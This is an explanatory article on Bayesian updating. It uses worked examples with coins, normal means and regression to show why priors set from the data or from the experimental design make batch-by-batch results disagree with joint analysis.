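# Data-dependent priors and the agreement between batch-wise and joint Bayesian updating

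## What does it mean for batch-wise and joint updating to agree?

Bayesian statistics is a method for learning about an unknown quantity from data. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the values the quantity might have, and uses the data to update it to a new distribution, the posterior. If she chooses the prior before seeing the data and doesn't revise that choice afterward, her updating has sequential coherence, which means she gets the same posterior whether she processes the data all at once or batch by batch, using the posterior from each batch as the prior for the next.

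Many analysts compute the centre or spread of the prior from the same data they then use to update it. With such a data-dependent prior, updating batch by batch usually gives a different answer from updating on all the data at once. Working through the ordinary case, in which the prior does not depend on the data, helps show which kinds of dependence cause the disagreement.

### Bayes' rule and a coin

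A bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin. They look alike, but one kind lands heads with probability 3/4 and the other with probability 1/4. Someone draws a coin and wants to know which kind it is. The unknown quantity, usually written θ (theta), is the coin's chance of heads, either 3/4 or 1/4. Before any toss, each value has a probability of 1/2, and these probabilities are called the prior.

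Now the coin comes up heads. The likelihood is the probability of this result under each value of θ: 3/4 for the heads-prone coin, 1/4 for the other. Bayes' rule combines the likelihood with the prior. With A for the data, and the upright bar read as "given",

p(θ | A) = p(θ) p(A | θ) / p(A).

The term p(A) is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over the prior. Here it is 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/2, so the posterior for the heads-prone coin is (1/2 × 3/4) ÷ 1/2 = 3/4. Because p(A) is the same for every θ, it only rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one, and statisticians often leave it out and write ∝ ("is proportional to") instead of =.

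Suppose a second toss also gives heads. The prior is now 3/4 against 1/4. Multiplying by the likelihoods gives 9/16 and 1/16, and rescaling gives the heads-prone coin a probability of 0.9. Someone who learns both results at once starts from 1/2, uses the likelihoods 9/16 and 1/16 for the pair, and also arrives at 0.9.

A common prior for an unknown proportion is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), where the hyperparameters a and b set the shape of the prior. Observing s successes and f failures turns Beta(a, b) into Beta(a + s, b + f). The textbook chapter *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses* applies this to Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in which 26 of 40 participants delivered what they took to be a severe electric shock. A fictional psychologist expects few people to obey and starts from Beta(1, 10). The chapter spreads the results over three imaginary days, with 1 of 10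 obeying, then 17 of 20, then 8 of 10. The psychologist's distribution becomes Beta(2, 19), then Beta(19, 22), then Beta(27, 24). With the days reversed, it becomes Beta(9, 12), then Beta(26, 15), then again Beta(27, 24). After the first day, the average estimate of obedience is about 10% in the original order and 43% in the reversed order, but both orders end with the same distribution, as does a single update on all 40 participants.

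### The identity and its two conditions

None of this is special to coins or beta distributions. Caticha (2008), in *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics*, gives a general derivation, which takes three lines. Call the two batches A and B. Updating on A gives

p(θ | A) = p(θ) p(A | θ) / p(A).

Using that posterior as the prior for B gives

p(θ | A) p(B | θ) / p(B | A) = p(θ) p(A | θ) p(B | θ) / [p(A) p(B | A)].

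The denominator on the right is the probability of A times the probability of B given A, which is just the probability of both, p(A, B). So the two-step result is exactly what Bayes' rule delivers for the two batches together:

p(θ | A, B) ∝ p(θ) p(A | θ) p(B | θ).

The right-hand side is a product, and swapping A and B leaves it unchanged.

This result assumes two conditions. The first is a fixed prior, meaning that both routes start from the same p(θ). If an analyst computed the prior from A on one route and from A and B together on the other, the two products would start from different functions, and the next section shows that they would then generally end at different ones.

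The other condition is that the batches are independent given θ. If we knew θ, batch A would give us no further information about batch B. This is weaker than saying that the batches are independent outright. The proof in *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses* assumes both, but outright independence is unnecessary and usually false. With the coin from the bag, the probability of heads on the first toss is 1/2, but after one head the probability of another is 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8, because the first toss is evidence about which coin was drawn. If the tosses were independent outright, we could learn nothing about the coin by tossing it.

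When the batches are dependent even given θ, the analyst has to replace p(B | θ) with p(B | θ, A), the likelihood of B given both θ and the observed A. Batch-wise and joint updating then still agree, but the analyst must keep A to compute the second likelihood. Caticha prefers to describe such batches as one complicated experiment. In practice, problems arise when people multiply p(A | θ) by p(B | θ) anyway, and a later section covers the consequences.

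Harold Jeffreys stated the result in a 1938 paper on significance tests in the *Proceedings of the Royal Society*. Wagenmakers, in *Bayes Factors for Those who Hate Bayes Factors, Part II*, quotes him as writing that "it does not matter in what order we introduce our data", provided that the starting data and the additional data are the same in both cases. Jeffreys concluded that inverse probability, as Bayesian reasoning was then called, cannot lead to inconsistencies. He was comparing analysts who start from the same place, and a prior that changes with the data removes that common starting point.

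### Three requirements that people run together

Jeffreys's remark is about order. Writers on the subject often conflate this with two related ideas, but the three are worth distinguishing because a method can satisfy one without the others.

Order invariance means that the final posterior does not depend on which batch the analyst processes first. Prior sufficiency means that the latest posterior carries everything needed from past data, so the analyst can use it as the next prior and discard the old data. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, illustrates the difference with a manager. Two new hires with identical references each do one task well and one badly, in opposite orders. Order invariance requires the manager to think equally well of both afterwards. The manager has also watched another worker for a year and come to hold exactly the belief about that worker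 that the reference supports about a new hire. If this worker and a new hire both do well on their next task, prior sufficiency requires the manager's opinion of each to move by the same amount, because the source of the earlier belief should make no difference.

The third requirement, the martingale condition, looks forward. Today's distribution must equal the average of the distributions one expects to hold after the next batch, with each possible batch weighted by how probable it seems today:

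p(θ | A) = Σ p(B | A) p(θ | A, B), summing over the possible batches B.

After one head, the probability of the heads-prone coin is 0.75. The next toss will be heads with probability 5/8, which would raise it to 0.9, or tails with probability 3/8, which would lower it to 0.5. The average is 5/8 × 0.9 + 3/8 × 0.5 = 0.75, the same as the current probability. Someone who expects their probability to be higher on average after the next toss has reason to raise it now. The condition that the expected future probability equals the current one is also called "conservation of expected evidence", as noted in a comment thread under *Polarization is not standard Bayesian*.

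Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, use plain "coherence" for the martingale condition applied to predictions, whereas Wagenmakers uses it for the agreement between batch-wise and joint analysis. Neither sense has much to do with accuracy. Reason and colleagues stress that a model can predict accurately for every input and still violate the martingale condition, which concerns how predictions change, not how good they are. They also treat the condition as local, so a procedure may satisfy it for one target and one planned batch and fail it for another.

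Exact conditioning on a single joint model satisfies all three requirements. A joint model is one probability distribution, fixed at the start, over θ and every batch that might arrive. Order invariance follows because p(θ | A, B) is the same conditional distribution whichever batch the analyst reads first. Prior sufficiency follows from the batches' independence given θ, because the likelihood of B then does not depend on A. The martingale condition follows from the law of total probability.

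Conditioning on the same facts a second time changes nothing, which matters for priors built from data. Once someone knows that the coin came up heads, the probability that it did is one whichever coin it is, so "learning" it again leaves the posterior at 0.75. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) argues that this insensitivity to redundant information singles out Bayes' rule. Multiplying by the likelihood of the same head a second time is a different operation, and it gives 0.9, which would be correct only if there had been two heads.

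### How the requirements come apart

Procedures that depart from exact conditioning can keep some of these properties and lose others. In *Divisible Updating*, Cripps (2018) calls an updating rule divisible if one combined update gives the same result as several partial updates. In his main example of a rule that is not divisible, taken from work by Epstein, Noor and Sandroni, a learner moves only part of the way from her old belief to the Bayesian posterior. Suppose she moves halfway each time and is given the coin from the bag. A head takes her from 0.5 to 0.625, and a tail then takes her to about 0.491. If the tail comes first, she ends at about 0.509. If she treats the two tosses as one result, she stays at 0.5, which is the sensible answer because a head and a tail cancel out exactly for these two coins.

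Her rule still satisfies the martingale condition, because the expected posterior equals her old belief, and averaging the posterior with her old belief does not change that expectation. It also satisfies prior sufficiency as long as she updates toss by toss, since she then needs only her current belief and the next toss. These two properties together therefore do not guarantee that batch-wise and joint updating agree. In a version of the paper revised in June 2020, Cripps explains why this is a problem even for someone not committed to Bayesian updating. An agent may insist that uninformative evidence should leave her beliefs unchanged, but unless her rule is divisible, she may react to such evidence when it arrives in pieces, and a long enough string of worthless signals could move her beliefs arbitrarily far.

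The opposite failure is also possible. Suppose a learner overreacts by squaring every likelihood before applying Bayes' rule. Her batch-wise and joint answers always agree, because the square of a product is the product of the squares, and the order of the data doesn't affect them. But the martingale condition fails. Starting from 0.75, her belief rises to about 0.964 after a head and falls to 0.25 after a tail. If she forecasts the next toss in the ordinary way, she gives heads a probability of 5/8, which makes her expected next belief about 0.70. She therefore expects her confidence to fall but does not lower it in advance.

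Cripps proves that, given three mild axioms, a learner who follows any divisible rule converts her belief by some fixed one-to-one transformation, applies Bayes' rule to the result, and converts it back. For the squaring learner, the transformation is the square root of the odds. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) restates the theorem and calls such rules essentially Bayesian. If the rule must also satisfy the martingale condition, the transformation has to be the identity, and the rule is Bayes' rule. Passing the batch test is therefore weaker evidence of sound updating than it looks, although failing it shows that the analyst is not conditioning exactly on one joint model.

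Some recent statistical methods start from the martingale condition and handle any further requirements separately. *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) proposes replacing the explicit prior with a rule for predicting the next observation. The analyst uses the rule to simulate a very long run of future data and takes the resulting spread of estimates as the posterior. Ordinary Bayesian inference is a special case. In *Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares*, Agnoletto, Rigon and Dunson (2026) point out that the usual parametric versions, which adjust the estimate a little after each observation, typically give answers that depend on the order of the data. They design an update for regression whose posterior mean does not depend on the order, even though the implied model treats observations as interchangeable only in the long run.

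Approximation can also make results depend on the order of the data. Users of BEHR, a program for analysing astronomical data, found that entering several datasets one after another gave results that varied with their order. The theory was sound, and the post *ab posteriori ad priori* traces the fault to a shortcut, since corrected, in which the program approximated each posterior before using it as the next prior.

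People can be insensitive to the order of signals and still violate prior sufficiency. Sarnoff had participants guess a hidden state from four signals in a row, reporting a belief after each one. The same participants also did one-shot tasks with a supplied prior and a single signal, so that she could compare how they reacted to a belief they had formed themselves with how they reacted to the same number when it was given to them. Only a quarter to a third of them were sensitive to order, but prior sufficiency failed both in that group and among the rest. Most people's beliefs over a sequence were more extreme than their one-shot answers implied, by as much as 15 percentage points. Her evidence suggests that people reconsider the whole sequence each time instead of updating their last answer. This protects them against order effects, but it also means that their last answer is not enough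 to predict the next. An analyst who recomputes her prior from all the data whenever new data arrive is in much the same position.

### How a prior can come to depend on data

"The prior depends on the data" can describe several different practices. One of them, taking the prior from earlier, separate data, is harmless. Ly, Etz and colleagues (2018), in *Replication Bayes factors from evidence updating*, illustrate this with two experiments on whether great apes anticipate that someone will act on a false belief. In the first, 20 of 30 apes looked first at the predicted target, which updates the flat prior Beta(1, 1) to Beta(21, 11). This posterior then serves as the prior for the second experiment, where 17 of 22 apes looked first at the predicted target. The result is Beta(38, 16), the same as updating the flat prior with the pooled count of 37 out of 52. The second experiment's prior came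 from data, but those data do not appear in its likelihood. Ly and colleagues quote Dennis Lindley's adage for this, "today's posterior is tomorrow's prior". The independence condition still applies, and it may not fully hold here, since 29 of the 30 apes tested in the second experiment had also taken part in the first.

The remaining practices let the data under analysis influence their own prior, to different degrees.

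- The prior may depend on the design of the study, such as its stopping rule, its sample size or the kind of measurement, without depending on the outcomes. This is a design-dependent prior. A standard case is the Jeffreys prior, a default that the analyst derives from the form of the likelihood and that therefore changes with the type of experiment. A post on Andrew Gelman's blog, *Combining independent evidence using Bayesian approach without standard Bayesian updating* (2017), presents a proposal for estimates such as climate sensitivity that merges the Jeffreys priors for different kinds of evidence, because ordinary updating gave much less accurate error rates.
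- It may depend on the covariates, the explanatory variables in a regression, for instance when the analyst scales the prior to how widely they vary. Agnoletto and colleagues note that many applications treat covariates as fixed, either because the experimenter set them or because the analysis is conditional on them, and on that view this is one more form of dependence on the design.
- It may depend on the outcomes, through hyperparameters that the analyst estimates from them.
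- Or the analyst may look at the results, decide that the prior was a poor choice, and revise it. No formula need be involved, which makes the dependence hard for anyone else to reconstruct.

Empirical Bayes estimates the hyperparameters from the outcomes and then updates as if they had been known all along. For example, an insurer cannot directly observe each customer's accident rate. The prior for any one customer is the distribution of rates across all customers. The insurer does not know that distribution either, so it estimates the hyperparameters from everyone's accident counts, treats those estimates as fixed, and applies Bayes' rule to each customer's own count. A customer with a bad year gets an estimated rate somewhat below what the raw count suggests, because the prior pulls it towards the average.

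The insurer has now used each count twice, once to estimate the prior, where it has a small effect, and once in the likelihood, where it has a large one. When next year's counts come in, the insurer can use the old posteriors as priors, or it can re-estimate the hyperparameters from both years and update on all the counts together. If the prior were fixed, both methods would give the same posteriors.

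## Why does a prior set from the data break the agreement?

The insurer's two methods use the same likelihoods but start from different priors, one estimated from last year's counts and the other from both years' counts. Rognon-Vael and Rossell (2025), in *Empirical Bayes for Data Integration*, note that empirical Bayes in general loses sequential coherence in this way.

### The general argument

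Write π(θ; A) for the prior that an analyst's rule produces from batch A, and π(θ; A, B) for the prior it produces from both batches. Suppose, as before, that the batches are independent given θ. Apart from rescaling, the two routes give

all at once: π(θ; A, B) p(A | θ) p(B | θ)

A, then B: π(θ; A) p(A | θ) p(B | θ).

Dividing the first line by the second cancels the likelihoods:

joint posterior / sequential posterior ∝ π(θ; A, B) / π(θ; A).

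The two posteriors agree only if the ratio on the right is the same for every θ. Two probability distributions with a constant ratio are identical, because each adds up to one. So agreement requires π(θ; A, B) = π(θ; A).

If the analyst starts with B instead, the same steps require π(θ; A, B) = π(θ; B), provided her rule ignores the order of the batches. Combined with the earlier condition, π(θ; A, B) = π(θ; A), this gives π(θ; A) = π(θ; B). If agreement must hold for every pair of batches, any two datasets must produce the same prior, so the prior is fixed. A data-dependent prior can still give agreement on a particular pair by chance, for example when the rule uses only the sample mean and both batches have the same mean.

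The proviso about order matters when, for example, the rule sets the prior from only the first observation in the file. Adding batch B at the end doesn't change that prior, so batch-wise and joint updating agree as long as the data stay in the recorded order. But if shuffling the file puts a different observation first, the prior and posterior both change, so the result is no longer order-invariant.

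The cancellation works only where the likelihoods are positive, so a rule can reshape the prior where they are zero without breaking the agreement. Suppose observations are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and θ. An observation of 5 rules out every θ below 5, so reshaping the prior only in that region would not affect the posterior. This exception does not arise in most common models, including the normal model below, because every value of θ gives the data some positive likelihood.

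Nothing here depends on using a likelihood. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, update with a loss function l(θ, x), a penalty for how badly θ fits the observation x, and multiply the prior by exp(−l) where Bayes' rule would multiply it by the likelihood. Writing ψ for the update and π for the prior, they require

ψ(l(θ, x₂), ψ(l(θ, x₁), π)) = ψ(l(θ, x₁) + l(θ, x₂), π).

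The left side of the equation updates on x₁ and then x₂, and the right side updates once on the combined loss. Both sides use the same prior π. An analyst with a data-dependent prior uses one prior on the left and a different one on the right, so the equation no longer describes what she is doing, even though she applies ψ correctly in every update.

In later work on loss-based updating, *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) calls the requirement a central desideratum. *Valid belief updates for prequentially additive loss functions arising in Semi-Modular Inference* (2022) treats it as axiomatic for a belief update and requires it to hold for every partition of the data, taken in any order. Checking the property for two batches is enough, because it then extends to any number.

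### A worked example

Suppose each observation follows a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1, written N(θ, 1). The analyst uses N(sample mean, 1) as her prior for θ.

A prior with variance 1 carries the same weight as one observation. After n observations, the posterior mean is therefore the average of n + 1 values, the n observations and the prior's centre, and the posterior variance is 1/(n + 1).

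This prior resembles the unit information prior, which depends on the data and carries as much information as one observation. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) explains that the unit information prior is implicit in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a popular score for comparing statistical models, even though the BIC formula contains no prior.

Suppose batch A has four observations with mean 1 and batch B has four with mean 3. If the analyst starts with A, her prior is N(1, 1) and her posterior is N(1, 1/5), which has the same weight as five observations averaging 1. Batch B adds four observations averaging 3, so her final mean is (5 × 1 + 4 × 3) / 9 = 17/9. Starting with B gives 19/9. If she takes all eight observations together, their mean is 2, so the prior is N(2, 1) and the posterior mean is 2.

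| Route | Centre of the prior | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight observations at once | 2 | 2.000 | 1/9 |
| A, then B | 1 | 1.889 | 1/9 |
| B, then A | 3 | 2.111 | 1/9 |
| Each batch alone, posteriors multiplied | 1 and 3 | 2.000 | 1/10 |
| Fixed N(0, 1) prior, any route | 0 | 1.778 | 1/9 |

Each batch has four observations, but the one processed first counts as five. Cripps objects to updating rules with this sort of asymmetry because, if the order of processing affects the final belief, the belief the learner happened to start from has a privileged role in the result.

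The general argument gives the exact size of the gap. The ratio of the priors N(2, 1) and N(1, 1) is proportional to e^θ, and multiplying a normal distribution by e^θ raises its mean by its variance. The posterior variance here is 1/9, so the mean rises from 17/9 to 2.

The first three routes give the same variance, so the analyst can't tell from the stated uncertainty that the answer depends on the route. The gap of 1/9 is a third of the posterior standard deviation. It shrinks as the sample grows, as a later section works out, but here it changes her probability that θ exceeds 2 from 50% after the joint analysis to 37% after taking A first or 63% after taking B first. Someone who knew her habits could offer her bets based on the difference.

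She might try to avoid choosing an order by analysing each batch separately and multiplying the two posteriors, N(1, 1/5) and N(3, 1/5). The product has mean 2, which matches the joint analysis only because the batches are the same size. Its variance, 1/10, is too small. Each posterior includes a prior worth one observation, so the product contains ten observations' worth of information, although she has only eight observations.

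With a fixed prior, the product of the two posteriors includes the prior twice, and the standard remedy is to divide by it once. Here the two posteriors contain different priors, so it is unclear which to remove. Dividing by the prior from A gives 2.111, the same answer as starting with B, while dividing by the prior from B gives 1.889.

The fixed prior N(0, 1) gives 16/9, or 1.778, whether the batches are analysed together or one at a time in either order. After the first batch, the mean is 0.8 if that batch is A and 2.4 if it is B, and the second batch brings it to 1.778 in both cases. This agreement doesn't make 1.778 a better estimate than 2. The prior has pulled the estimate towards zero, and if zero was a poor guess, all the calculations give the same worse answer. Analysts take priors from data largely to avoid this problem. Rognon-Vael and Rossell consider studies in which earlier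 findings suggest which variables matter, and warn that an expert who badly misjudges how far to trust those findings may do worse than one who ignores them.

### The model behind the answer

The data-centred prior affects the joint analysis too. With a flat prior, which favours no value of θ over another, the posterior for these eight observations would be N(2, 1/8). The data-centred prior leaves the mean at 2 but reduces the variance to 1/9, as if there had been a ninth observation exactly equal to the average of the other eight.

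This is the usual complaint that such methods use the data twice. Holcblat and Grønneberg (2018) point out in *On Econometric Inference and Multiple Use of the Same Data* that Bayes' rule cannot supply the extra precision, because conditioning again on known data changes nothing, as in the coin example. They quote the statistician James Berger, who concedes that, in strict logic, the criticism of data-dependent priors "cannot be refuted".

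Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes*, add that the answer then depends on which estimator the analyst used for the hyperparameters, even though the likelihood is the same. Suppose she centres her prior on the median of the first batch, and the median of batch A is 0.5. If she takes A first, she ends at 1.833 instead of 1.889, although she has no new evidence about θ and has only summarised the old evidence differently.

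*Bayesian Interpretation of Some Empirical Bayes Procedures in Hierarchical Models* (Osiewalski, 2024) shows that the analyst's posterior for a normal mean θ, with the prior centred on the sample average, would be correct if the prior were flat and every pair of observations were slightly negatively correlated given θ. Negative correlation means that errors tend to cancel, so the average is more precise than it would be with independent observations. But the analyst stated a model with independent observations and a proper normal prior, so the posterior she reported belongs to a different model.

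Osiewalski's formula also helps explain the disagreement between batches. It gives a correlation of −1/19 between any two of four observations and −1/71 between any two of eight. If the eight-observation model were true, any four of the eight would also have correlation −1/71, so the model for batch A alone is not the one implied by the model for A and B together. An analyst who reports on A and later on all the data has therefore switched models. An analyst who instead updates her posterior from A is following a different procedure, because she multiplies that posterior by a likelihood for B that treats the observations as independent.

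Exact conditioning on a single joint model guarantees agreement, but here no single model covers all the routes. Polson and colleagues object more strongly, writing that a posterior of this kind is not a coherent summary of belief under any joint probability assignment. Osiewalski's construction provides a joint model for each sample size, but the flat prior in this example spreads its weight evenly over an infinite range and cannot add up to one. The model is therefore not a probability distribution, so it is not a counterexample to their claim.

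### When the prior collapses to a point

So far the analyst has taken only the centre of the prior from the data and kept the variance at 1. If she fixes the variance at v instead, each sequential answer differs from the joint answer by 1/(1 + 8v). This difference is negligible for a very wide prior (about 0.001 when v is 100) but large for a narrow one. When v is 0.1, taking A first gives 1.44 and taking B first gives 2.56.

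She might also estimate the spread from the data, usually by choosing the centre and spread that maximise the marginal likelihood. Giordano (2023), in *Can you use data to choose your prior?*, works through the case of a single observation X from N(θ, 1) and a prior N(μ, σ²). Averaged over that prior, X has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1 + σ². The density at X is highest when μ = X, and it then rises as the variance falls. The prior that maximises the marginal likelihood therefore has σ = 0, so both the prior and the posterior put all their probability on the single value X.

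The same problem arises with other distributions besides the normal. The marginal likelihood is an average of the likelihood over the prior, so it can't exceed the likelihood's maximum. An analyst who may choose any prior reaches that maximum by putting all the prior weight on the value of θ that fits the data best.

In the worked example, batch A now makes the analyst certain that θ is 1. Batch B then arrives with a mean of 3. If θ were 1, the mean of four observations would have a standard deviation of 1/2, so this result is four standard deviations from what she expected. But neither this batch nor any later data can change her mind, because every value of θ other than 1 has prior probability zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood is zero. If she had started with B, she would be equally certain that θ is 3, and if she had used both batches together, she would be certain that it is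 2.

Nobody would deliberately use this rule for a single mean, but ordinary empirical Bayes can produce the same result. Osiewalski examines a standard version for many units, each with its own unknown mean and one noisy observation, where the analyst estimates the centre and variance of the prior from the observations. If the observations vary by no more than roughly what noise alone would produce, the estimated prior variance is zero. The posterior then places every unit's mean at the overall average with certainty. With slightly more scatter, the posterior probability that all the means are equal jumps from one to zero. If an insurer used a rule like this and its customers happened to have similar records in the first year, it would conclude that they all had the same accident rate. If it then used those posteriors as its priors for later years, no later accidents could change that conclusion.

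Rognon-Vael and Rossell describe the corresponding failure in variable selection, where the analyst wants to know which of many candidate variables have any effect. The estimated prior can set the probability that a variable has no effect to exactly 0 or 1. They consider this more serious than the loss of agreement between batches, because it produces poor inferences even for people who don't care about Bayesian principles.

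Giordano proposes restricting the choice of priors before looking at the data, for example by fixing σ at some large value and estimating only μ. This prevents the collapse, but the batch-wise and joint answers still differ, and someone has to decide how large σ should be. He argues that this decision amounts to choosing a prior, and that empirical Bayes is better understood as fitting a larger model (see the section on hierarchical models).

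### Recomputing the prior at each step

The analyst can remove the disagreement by starting over when batch B arrives. She discards her posterior from A, computes a new prior from all eight observations, and updates it on all eight. As long as her rule for computing the prior ignores the order of the observations, she reports N(2, 1/9) whichever batch came first.

Some statistical methods deliberately set the prior from the data. Mulder, Hoijtink and Gu (2019), in *Default Bayesian Model Selection of Constrained Multivariate Normal Linear Models*, propose a test for comparing hypotheses about group means and regression coefficients. It uses a small fraction of the information in the data to set the prior and the rest to compare the hypotheses. They acknowledge that the test is not coherent under sequential updating, because the prior shifts slightly with every new batch, and they tell users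 to recompute the evidence each time. Recomputing takes little work because the prior and the posterior depend on the data only through a few sums of squares and cross-products for each group. The user can add the new batch's sums to the stored ones without going back to the full data.

In the worked example, the analyst would need only the number of observations and their total: 4 observations totalling 4 after batch A, and 8 totalling 16 after both batches. Other rules for setting the prior require more information. If she centres her prior on the median, she has to keep every observation, because the medians of two batches don't determine the median of the combined data.

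The analyst gives up prior sufficiency. After batch A, her distribution is N(1, 1/5). A colleague could hold the same distribution because an expert supplied it, and treat it as a fixed prior. When both see batch B, the colleague's mean moves to 1.889 and the analyst's moves to 2. They disagree, despite having held the same belief and seen the same evidence, because their earlier beliefs came from different sources.

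Recomputing the prior can also be impractical. Rognon-Vael and Rossell are mainly interested in studies where the analyst has her own data but only summaries of earlier work. In one of their applications, she has full data on human colon cancer but only a list of the genes found to be important in an experiment on mice, so she can't recompute a prior from the mouse data. The appeal of "today's posterior is tomorrow's prior" was that it made old data unnecessary, but recomputing the prior requires those data or the right summaries of them.

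Recomputing also violates the martingale condition. After batch A, the analyst's variance for θ is 1/5, and she forecasts that the mean of batch B will be near 1, with a variance of 1/5 + 1/4 = 9/20. Her recomputed posterior will have a variance of 1/9 and a mean halfway between 1 and the mean of B, so the variance of that future posterior mean is a quarter of 9/20, or 9/80. The average of the distributions she expects to hold therefore has a variance of 1/9 + 9/80, about 0.224, but her present distribution has a variance of 0.2, so by her own forecast she is too confident now. If she planned to carry her posterior forward, the same calculation would give exactly 0.2. In the most extreme case, the collapsed prior, recomputing would take her from certainty that θ is 1 to certainty that it is 2.

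Error Statistics' *Can You change Your Bayesian prior?* (2015) quotes the statistician David Cox, who wrote in 2006 that there is "nothing intrinsically inconsistent in changing prior assessments" in the light of data. He worried, however, that people could make even very surprising effects seem plausible after the fact. In the worked example, the four observations in batch B have a mean of 3. For an analyst with the fixed prior N(0, 1), that is about 2.7 standard deviations from what she expected, which is a good reason to check the data or doubt the prior. If she recentres the prior on 3, the same result matches the prior's expected value exactly, and a reader who sees only the new prior cannot tell that the result was surprising.

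## Do priors that depend only on the design of the experiment break it too?

The order of the data can matter under the rule for choosing priors that Harold Jeffreys published in 1946, although he had written in 1938 that it does not. The rule uses only the design of the experiment, including the plan for when to stop, and not the outcomes. An analyst who follows it uses each observation just once, in the likelihood, but may still get different posteriors by processing two batches in different orders.

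### Jeffreys's rule

An analyst who knows little about θ may want a prior that favours no value over another. A flat prior does this on one scale but may fail to on another. If a coin's chance of heads, p, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, then p² has a 50% chance of being below 1/4, so the prior on p² is not flat. Kass and Wasserman (1996) explain in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* that Jeffreys's rule avoids this problem, because applying it to p or to p² gives the same prior, expressed on different scales.

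The rule makes the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, √I(θ), where

I(θ) = −E[d² log p(x | θ) / dθ²].

The second derivative measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves. The sharper the curve, the better the data distinguish θ from nearby values. The E denotes an average over all datasets the experiment could produce if θ were the true value. This average makes the prior depend on the design, because the sampling plan determines which datasets are possible and how probable each one is.

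One toss of a coin has Fisher information 1/(p(1 − p)). A whole experiment has that amount multiplied by the number of tosses one would expect under the plan, so Jeffreys's prior is

p^(−1/2) (1 − p)^(−1/2) × √(expected number of tosses).

If the plan is to toss n times, the expected number of tosses is n for every p, so it drops out when the analyst rescales the prior, which is then Beta(1/2, 1/2). If the plan is to toss until the r-th head, the expected number is r/p, which is large when heads are rare. The prior is then proportional to p^(−1) (1 − p)^(−1/2), or Beta(0, 1/2). This prior is improper (its total weight is infinite), but it gives a proper posterior after the first head.

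### The same tosses in two orders

Kass and Wasserman use these two plans to show how the order comes to matter. Someone tosses a coin a fixed number of times, then keeps tossing until the next head. Suppose the first batch gives 3 heads in 10 tosses, and in the second batch the head comes on the fifth toss.

An analyst who starts with the ten tosses uses the prior Beta(1/2, 1/2). After 3 heads and 7 tails, her posterior is Beta(3.5, 7.5). The second batch adds 1 head and 4 tails, so she ends with Beta(4.5, 11.5), whose mean is 0.281. If she starts with the other batch, her prior is Beta(0, 1/2). That batch updates it to Beta(1, 4.5), and the ten tosses then give Beta(4, 11.5), whose mean is 0.258.

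Both routes use the same 4 heads and 11 tails, and their answers differ by half a head only because they start from different priors. The gap between the posterior means is about a fifth of a posterior standard deviation here, and it would be negligible with hundreds of heads.

The previous section's argument still applies, except that agreement now requires the two designs, rather than the two sets of outcomes, to produce the same prior. If both batches had consisted of a fixed number of tosses, the prior would have been Beta(1/2, 1/2) for both batch-wise and joint updating, and the answers would have matched. Jeffreys's rule breaks the agreement only when the designs differ in a way that changes the Fisher information by more than a constant factor.

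The analyst could also avoid the problem by planning both batches at the start, working out one prior for the whole plan, and using that fixed prior throughout. The disagreement arises when she applies the rule to whichever batch she has.

Under some default rules, the prior depends on how the analyst records the data. Kass and Wasserman give an example from Peter McCullagh that uses the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. If observations follow a Cauchy distribution, so do their reciprocals. The right Haar prior, which is based on the symmetries of the model, differs depending on whether the analyst records the observations or their reciprocals. Jeffreys's original rule does not have this defect, because relabelling the data leaves the Fisher information unchanged.

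### The likelihood principle

A design-dependent prior also violates the likelihood principle, which states that two experiments with proportional likelihoods should lead to the same inferences. Suppose two people each report 3 heads in 12 tosses. The first planned to toss 12 times, and the second planned to stop at the third head. The probabilities of their results are 220p³(1 − p)⁹ and 55p³(1 − p)⁹, which differ only by a constant factor, so any fixed prior would give both people the same posterior. Under Jeffreys's rule, the prior depends on when each person planned to stop, so the posterior mean is 0.269 for the first and 0.240 for the second.

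Kass and Wasserman mention a possible defence of this dependence on the design, which is that the choice of design is itself informative. That defence is hard to apply to the coin. Someone who decides to keep tossing until a head appears presumably doesn't think that heads are extremely rare, since the experiment could then take a very long time. Yet Jeffreys's rule moves prior weight towards p = 0 under that plan.

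A better defence is that the prior was never meant to describe anyone's beliefs. According to Kass and Wasserman, Jeffreys had come to regard such priors by the 1950s as conventions that scientists could settle by international agreement, as they had settled units of measurement. On this view, the prior compensates for how much the experiment can be expected to reveal about each value of p. But the posterior is then no longer simply a belief that the analyst can carry into her next experiment.

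### Zellner's g-prior

Regression also has a standard design-dependent prior, Arnold Zellner's g-prior. The analyst explains an outcome by covariates, arranged in a table X with one row per observation, and the noise has variance σ². The g-prior for the coefficients β is a normal distribution, usually centred on zero, with covariance gσ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, where the number g sets how wide the prior is. With a single covariate, XᵀX is the sum of its squared values.

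Precision is the inverse of the variance. The data have precision XᵀX/σ² and the prior has precision XᵀX/(gσ²), so the prior carries 1/g as much information as the data whose covariates were used to compute it. Bayes' rule adds the two precisions. If the analyst computes the prior from the batch she analyses first, the total precision depends on which batch comes first.

The last two columns of the table show a case with one covariate, σ² = 1 and g = 4. The squared covariate values sum to 4 in batch A and 16 in batch B, and the least-squares slope is 2 in each batch.

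| Route | Posterior precision × σ² | Value | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once | (1 + 1/g)(X_AᵀX_A + X_BᵀX_B) | 25 | 1.600 |
| A, then B | (1 + 1/g)X_AᵀX_A + X_BᵀX_B | 21 | 1.905 |
| B, then A | X_AᵀX_A + (1 + 1/g)X_BᵀX_B | 24 | 1.667 |

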